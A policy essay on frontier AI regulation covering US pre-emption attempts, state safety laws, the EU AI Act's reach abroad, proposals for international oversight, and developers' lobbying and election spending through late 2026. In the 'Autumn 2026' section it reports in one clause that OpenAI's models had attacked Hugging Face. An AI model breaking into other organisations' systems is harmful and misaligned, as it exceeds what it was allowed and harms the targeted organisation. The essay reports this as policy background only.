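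Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws also failed.

President Trump then acted alone, through an executive order of 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would displace those laws.

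An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one unless it relies on a power that Congress has granted. The National Law Review pointed out that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the order. Illinois followed seven months later. In September 2026, the official summary of SB 813 still described SB 53 as existing law.

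Without a new act of Congress, the government or a company would have to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution to defeat it. The order mainly suggests that state AI laws unlawfully burden commerce between the states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. Like that law, the frontier AI laws treat local and out-of-state companies the same. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that MultiState thinks may help the law survive legal challenges.

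Free speech may be the better ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework also forces it to state opinions on a controversial subject. The state would answer that it is asking for facts about how a company manages a dangerous product, as governments do in many industries. The state seems to have the stronger argument on test results and incident reports, but this is less clear for a company's view of which risks are acceptable.

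Congress could end these disputes with a statute. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the Trump administration has continued to push for one that would replace state rules. The administration had not obtained it by September 2026, when the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that does not pre-empt any state law.

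In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk mentions. The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Until then, the outgoing majority can still try to attach pre-emption to a bill that has to pass, although most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate.

After that, a federal law that only blocks states from regulating AI looks unlikely. The president could veto a strict federal law that leaves state laws in place. The plausible route is a bargain in which Congress adopts national safety duties and the states lose some of their power over frontier developers. Both sides would have to give up something important, so the state laws may well remain the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk for some time.

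### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a national rule argue that a developer sells the same model in all fifty states and can hardly train a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state sets the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Companies already face different incident-reporting deadlines, registration rules and audit duties, and twenty more states could add their own.

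The federal government is also better equipped for the job. It has weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work, diplomats who can negotiate with the EU and China, and intelligence on foreign hackers. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not offered an alternative. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported Pritzker as saying that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office made the same case for SB 813, which he wrote. States have also learned from one another, as when Illinois took California's text and added an audit. Other legislatures can see how the audits work before they copy them.

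The three state laws are largely alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a common regulatory model in them, and their thresholds, definitions of risk and most of their required documents match. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid all three laws. The main duties fall only on companies with revenue above half a billion dollars, for which filing the same incident report in three places is just a nuisance. An annual audit costs more, but so far only one state requires it.

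The case for uniform rules would be much stronger if state laws conflicted, for example if one state required a company to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. Even then, it would only justify a federal law that keeps the existing duties. Pre-empting state laws without replacing those duties would save companies some paperwork, but it would also remove the requirement to tell any state authority when a stolen model had caused a death.

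## Whether EU rules change what happens outside the EU

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for markets beyond its borders without negotiating with anyone. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two. Apple, for instance, moved the iPhone to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, shortly before an EU law required it in Europe alone. In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law, as Brazil did with data protection.

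The first form can lead to the second. A company that already follows an EU rule everywhere loses little if its own government adopts the rule, and its competitors then have to bear the same cost.

A de facto effect exists only if a company does something abroad that it would not have done without the EU rule. This is hard to detect among frontier developers because several of them were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it.

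### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford argues that the effect depends on five conditions:

- the EU market is too large for companies to give up;
- the EU has the capacity to write and enforce its rules;
- the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is lawful almost everywhere;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers;
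- companies cannot cheaply split their product or its production by region.

The size of the market is the least doubtful factor. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said 37% of its businesses used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. No leading developer appears to have left because of the AI Act. But postponing a European launch costs much less than leaving, especially for a developer that is short of chips and can use the ones it has to serve customers elsewhere in the meantime.

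The EU's capacity to regulate is weaker than its reputation suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Britain has no frontier AI law, but its AI Security Institute, a technical body with good contacts, tested the model and published its findings. That was more than the EU had achieved with the world's most detailed AI law. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that, of eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic. The Commission could not yet demand access to the model.

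The EU's rules on coverage and fines are stricter than those in the American state laws, but its rules on publication are not, and New York requires incident reports sooner than the EU does. A company that follows the strictest rule on each subject will therefore follow New York law on some subjects.

The fourth condition holds for sales but not for internal use. A developer that moves its training from Paris to Texas still has to obey the Act if it wants European customers, because the duties apply to any model sold in the EU. The Act may not cover internal use at all, and if it does, a company can avoid the duties by keeping an unreleased model away from its European staff.

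The last condition matters most, and whether it is met depends on the duty. A developer trains a frontier model once, and what it learns from testing that model holds in every country, but it can vary almost everything after that by country.

| What the rules affect | Could a developer do it for the EU alone? |
|---|---|
| Choice of training data, including copyright opt-outs | Only by training a second model |
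| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Protection of the weights | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Public summary of training data | Yes, but anyone in the world can read it |
| Filters, vetting of customers and product features | Yes, by account or location |
| Release date | Yes |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes, and they stay confidential |

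The Act is therefore most likely to have a de facto effect outside the EU where it governs training, testing and security. The summaries of training content are a modest example, since writers outside the EU can read them too.

Safeguards are a harder case than the table suggests. Suppose a developer blocks requests for attack code from European accounts but not from American ones. A criminal with an American account could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so the AI Office could argue that filtering only European accounts does not meet the duty. The developer might reply that the American version would exist even if the company had never sold anything in Europe. No court has ruled on these arguments, but if the AI Office won, developers selling in the EU would have a legal reason to apply safeguards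 elsewhere too, even if they could cheaply offer separate versions.

### A prediction from 2022

In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and ChatGPT had not been released, Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* examined whether the Act would spread beyond the EU. It tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the law.

Their most confident forecast was about large American companies with high-risk systems. They expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some software that manages workers and certain legal technology, and a weaker one for products such as credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. Much depended on whether a company would need "early forking", their term for changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two versions in parallel. Nobody can check this forecast yet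 because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply.

They were more cautious about foundation models, which the proposal did not classify as high-risk. They thought developers might still adapt these models so that products built on them would meet EU requirements by default, and that lawmakers might add specific rules. Lawmakers did add such rules, so developers now face pressure more from their own duties than from their customers'.

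Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts about other governments have a mixed record. They expected China to borrow more from the Act than the United States would, but noted that China had already begun to write its own rules. China has continued to write its own rules, which have no equivalent of the Act's compute threshold. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter legislation, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. They also mentioned a possible "California effect", in which Californian rules would influence federal law. California's rules have instead spread to New York and Illinois.

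The US state laws are hard to credit to the EU. Their threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he signed before EU negotiators had agreed on the EU's threshold. An Illinois bill that would have given weight to the EU's Code of Practice did not become law. South Korea's broader law looks more like the EU's, but the resemblance is only weak evidence of copying, because similar problems can produce similar laws.

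The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reports that India looks to the Act for inspiration, while some civil society groups in South Africa worry about following European models uncritically. The institute argues that the Act, in its current form, does not work well as a model for other countries. European lawmakers left many dangers to other EU laws, such as those on cybercrime or online platforms, and a foreign government that copies the Act will not adopt all of those laws too. The institute examined nine kinds of malicious use and found that the Act covers only state surveillance well.

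That count is a little harsh. Lawmakers have since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, one of the gaps it lists, and the Code of Practice requires every signatory to cover biological weapons and cyber offence. But the Code supports the institute's wider argument, because a government that copied Article 55 would get neither the Code that makes its duties workable nor the AI Office that reads the reports.

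Delay has also damaged the Act's appeal as a model for other governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale. The investigation cited the postponed high-risk rules and the shortage of staff and money for enforcement. The damage may be temporary, since enforcement has only just begun and governments usually wait to see whether a law works before they copy it.

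### Models that Europeans could not use

If a company keeps a product out of the EU, the rules don't change the version it sells elsewhere. In July 2024, for example, Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

Although the Act had appeared in the Official Journal only days earlier, Meta told the news site Axios that the problem was data protection, specifically how it could train models on its European users' data. Irish regulators had asked it in June to pause that training. Meta also planned to release the models in Britain, which had kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, so its complaint was as much about how authorities would apply the law as about the text.

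Meta released the first of these models, in the Llama 3.2 family, in September 2024. The licence denied people living in the EU and companies based there rights to the multimodal versions, although they could still use products that others had built on them. Meta had trained one set of models for the world, then used the licence to separate the EU from other markets. Bradford's last condition can therefore hold during training but fail at release.

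That same summer, Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that obliges the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. Apple released the features there the following spring.

Claude Mythos is the most important case of 2026, and Anthropic said it limited access for security reasons. It gave the preview to twelve American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Most American companies had no access either, although large American banks got it before European ones. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported in April that the delay involved checks that the rollout would be secure. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions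 to have access so that competition stayed fair.

The Act may even have encouraged this caution. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the EU's guidance suggests staged access for vetted users as one safeguard, and that Anthropic has signed the Code. But European officials had not hoped for a safety measure that limited release to a few partners, most of them American.

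In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled a less powerful version of Mythos that it had released more widely. According to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, some early testers kept the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without it. The American export order changed what Europeans could use almost overnight, and no provision of the AI Act has had a similar effect on Americans.

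ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) stressed the delay. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. By then, the Commission had been able to demand access to models for five weeks. That power may have helped the talks, but no public evidence shows that it did.

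OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began its rollout, so it does not belong on the list of withheld models. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra before it got access to Mythos 5.

None of these companies publicly named the AI Act as its main reason for keeping a model from Europeans. That is some evidence against the claim that the Act drives frontier models away, but it is limited. The Act's duties for models did not yet apply when Meta made its decision, and a company that launches a few weeks late does not have to explain why. Companies also choose their explanations with an audience in mind, and may blame regulators to put pressure on them or cite security to look responsible.

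The Mythos affair damaged the EU's standing in a different way. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, which relays Politico's reporting, described the EU's lack of influence over the American companies that lead AI development. The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in the EU and accepting its conditions in return, so it gives the EU very little power over a model that the developer or its government does not want sold there.

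### Pressure from Washington

The AI Act is rarely the US government's main complaint about European technology law. Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he also criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection. That April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice, an objection aimed directly at the Act's rules for models.

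In August 2025 President Trump said he would impose additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or technology laws discriminated against American companies, and restrict exports of American chips to them. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. These threats mainly concerned digital taxes, fines and the two large EU laws on platforms. A government willing to use tariffs against those laws could also use them against a fine under the AI Act, and the Commission must take that into account when it considers penalties for OpenAI or Anthropic.

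The EU has answered that it has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory and that its laws treat companies alike wherever they come from. The Commission also maintained that its digital rules were not part of the trade deal it made with Trump in summer 2025.

On the AI Act, the EU has the stronger side of this argument. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies regardless of nationality, so the duties also cover Mistral and Chinese developers whose models exceed it. Washington can fairly point out that the duties still fall mostly on American companies, because they train most of the largest models. But California, New York and Illinois, which have no reason to protect European industry, have put safety duties on much the same companies. The complaint that the rules are burdensome is a separate one.

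It is hard to tell how far the pressure has worked. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules but left the model duties alone, which would be surprising if Washington had dictated the changes. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical harm it could do if other countries did not follow. They may fear retaliation, but they may also fear burdening European companies, which would be a concern whoever was president.

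The US has also been building an alternative through Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain. Washington wanted to turn it into a wider economic security pact, with an endorsement planned for 15 November in San Francisco. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the treatment of the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. A government that signs such a pact could later find it harder to adopt rules like the EU's, which could limit the de jure effect.

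### Proposals for an international body

The EU can also try to spread its approach by negotiation, which Siegmann and Anderljung included in their analysis. It had the chance to do so in three initiatives in autumn 2026.

Finland and Norway launched the broadest call on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and proposed that UN members explore a new international institution. The text is not binding and does not specify the capability thresholds at which the institution would convene governments, as the Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

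Von der Leyen's signature is slightly awkward because the EU's own requirement that developers use independent evaluators is in the voluntary Code, not the Act.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. French President Emmanuel Macron followed in November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that companies could sign alongside governments.

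| Initiative | What it would do | Supporters | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call | Explore a body that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models reach certain capabilities | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada and Singapore; von der Leyen | US, China, Britain, France, Italy, Poland |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Evaluate models before release | Canada; three European civil society groups | Not yet set up, so it has no members |
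| Paris Call | Companies allow some independent tests, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | US, China, Google, Meta |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, wants the UN to have a central role in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

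The main opponent is Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). China has not signed the call or the declaration, but it has made its own proposals for global governance, so its absence may not reflect the same opposition. Even sympathetic governments disagree about how much to harmonise. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

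Supporters also differ over what kind of body they want. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to count nuclear material under legally binding agreements. An AI equivalent would need a right to enter data centres or examine models, and governments would take years to negotiate one. A model's abilities are also much harder to measure than a stock of uranium. A body like the Financial Stability Board, which has no treaty behind it and cannot compel its members, could start within months, but a developer or government that ignored its advice would suffer little more than embarrassment.

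According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers an agency within the UN but has left the form open so that nobody, evidently meaning Trump, rejects it just for being a UN body.

One advantage of the Paris Call is that developers themselves have signed it. It has no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). For the companies that have also signed the EU's Code, the testing promise adds little in Europe. The promise could matter more to countries such as Bahrain or Canada, which have no comparable law.

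Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections gave the EU some hope of a wider agreement. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels was renewing its push because it expected a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies to help. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

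*How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that the Democrats still lack the votes to pass a law regulating AI, let alone to override the veto that Trump has threatened. A treaty would be harder still. The president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so Congress cannot make the United States join an international body against his will. Congress can hold hearings and attach conditions to spending, which may change the political mood in Washington but will not get the United States to sign an agreement before Trump changes his mind or leaves office in January 2029.

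European governments could make an agreement with Canada, Japan and others without the US. Its members could pool incident reports and share the cost of expert evaluators, which would help countries too small to test frontier models alone. They could also make market access conditional on common tests, so that a developer would risk losing far more customers than the EU has. They still could not inspect a model that an American company used only in the US.

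EU members have not yet agreed among themselves. Only eight of the 27 had a leader on the original Finnish and Norwegian list. At a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate a global agreement, and his French and Estonian colleagues also called for international work on the risks, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Two days later, Canada's AI minister called the proposed global safety board urgent but did not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

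## What developers have said about regulation, and what they have lobbied for

Leading developers have been asking governments for regulation since 2023, while also trying to weaken, delay or stop particular laws. A company can do both without hypocrisy, since it may want rules and still think a given bill is bad. But a general call for regulation doesn't commit a company to supporting any particular rule, so its actions when a government was about to decide on one are better evidence of what it wants.

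### The AI Act in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. Eight days later he told reporters in London that the EU's draft Act would over-regulate, and that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. European politicians objected, and on 26 May he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

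In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which TIME obtained through a freedom of information request and published in June 2023. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI argued, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed a proposal to treat software as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's final position did not put general-purpose systems in the high-risk category. That result can't be credited to OpenAI alone, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that the heaviest duties belonged with companies that chose a high-risk use.

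Altman's positions are easier to reconcile than his critics allowed, because the licences he proposed were for future models much more capable than GPT-3. But his proposal was for the United States, where nobody was about to adopt it, and it was far stricter than anything in the EU draft he complained about. An agency could have withdrawn a developer's licence, whereas the draft asked developers to assess risks, keep documents and disclose copyrighted training data.

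Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, opposed any rules for AI models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate only the products built on them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and shareholder, lobbied for the company. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding duties for foundation models. Under their proposal, developers would publish a description of each model, and governments would impose no sanctions at first.

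The three governments lost on the main point in the final Act. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment in the company. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies while negotiating with one of them.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to adopting the first American law on catastrophic risk from AI. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and so caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of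 damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that companies that left California would still be covered if they did business there. No comparable federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding law, at least for a while.

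In July, Anthropic had asked for large changes to the bill. It wanted the state to give up the power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new agency. Wiener accepted several of these requests, which softened the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, also on 21 August, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. This support was lukewarm, but it was more than OpenAI, Google or Meta offered.

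Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill, even though his company xAI was building a data centre that could train models large enough for it to cover. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also asked Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law based on model size could miss small but dangerous models. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which requires no audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which signatories are free to leave, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

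### Signing the Code in 2025

While experts were finishing the Code, companies campaigned to postpone the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called for a pause in June 2025. On 3 July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay covering the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused the next day. The delay that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 did not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

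The Commission published the Code on 10 July, and Mistral said the same day that it would sign. A week earlier, its chief executive had asked for a pause in the duties that the Code explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced their decisions over the next three weeks. The first official list, on 1 August, named 26 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter.

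The companies gave different reasons. Anthropic said the Code reflected principles of transparency and safety the company had long held. OpenAI announced plans to invest in European infrastructure at the same time and urged Europe to focus on building. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act and the Code might slow European AI, citing departures from copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach.

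Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code created legal uncertainties, and that its measures went far beyond the Act. His complaint about scope has some basis, because the Code requires external evaluators in many cases and Article 55 does not mention them. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta gave up the clearest guide to meeting its duties under the Act, which still apply.

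OpenAI and Anthropic were still signatories in October 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Neither Meta nor xAI has widely publicized any change in its position since 2025.

A signature is poor evidence that a company likes the law, because a company that thought the Act was a mistake would also want the practical benefits of signing.

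### Pre-emption and political money

The companies' public message in the United States had changed by early 2025. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a shift from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to talking about growth and competition with China. On 13 March OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. The covering letter by Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, opens with a line from one of President Trump's executive orders about enhancing America's "global dominance" in AI. OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. In its own submission that month, Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

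In 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to accept the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it, and Amodei called it too blunt in a newspaper article. After the block failed, the dispute continued in the 2026 congressional elections.

Most of the money went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports a single national framework. Public First, founded months later to oppose Leading the Future, supports stricter oversight and opposes pre-emption.

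| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million; Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

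Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported all the donations except Amodei's, which Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the vote, reported the spending and results.

Some of these sums are uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) tied $100 million to the venture capital firm, rather than $50 million, and may have counted pledges. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First and barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections. That condition matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money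 on campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the nonprofit's $80 million.

Much of the spending was on Alex Bores's June 2026 run in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, although money from OpenAI's president helped defeat Bores.

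OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. The money was theirs, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the company's global policy chief had been involved in conceiving the group. OpenAI's staff were not satisfied either. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that they pressured Brockman until he gave way. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) recounts that he dropped a second donation of $25 million that he had promised. He had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

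Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI law was being made. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Meta planned to put $45 million into one committee for state elections and $20 million into another for California alone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives to both parties through an ordinary corporate committee. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI networks together, but mostly to help Republicans in general, so that spending should not count as lobbying on AI rules.

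*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political spending, puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. It treats the money as one industry's attempt to buy influence. That is a fair complaint about the role of wealth in elections, but it obscures how the two networks wanted opposite things and spent millions against each other.

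It is unclear what the money achieved. By Sledge's count, only 5% of direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and many of Leading the Future's 41 winners were in safe seats. The group spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state regulation that its funders oppose. Public First helped to elect Wiener, who will bring his experience with SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress. But a network that mainly wants to stop federal legislation needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it, because regulation requires 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

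### Autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, two months after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for binding federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December and require the handful of companies at the frontier to undergo common tests and independent assessment, strengthen their cybersecurity and report incidents. He also wanted developers to be required to warn any organisation whose systems their models break into "during development or evaluation".

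The post also changed OpenAI's position on state law. Lehane had argued for one national rulebook in an earlier Fox News opinion piece. He now wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and should converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt. He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills.

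The timing makes these endorsements less impressive. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted. OpenAI's detailed plan for a federal law is also weaker than its call for one suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the center could not block the release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The AI Act does not require permission to release a model either, but it lets the Commission restrict the model afterwards.

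In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dissented three days later. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

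They all found something to sign on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what it asks of a company:

- internal controls on what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems;
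- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

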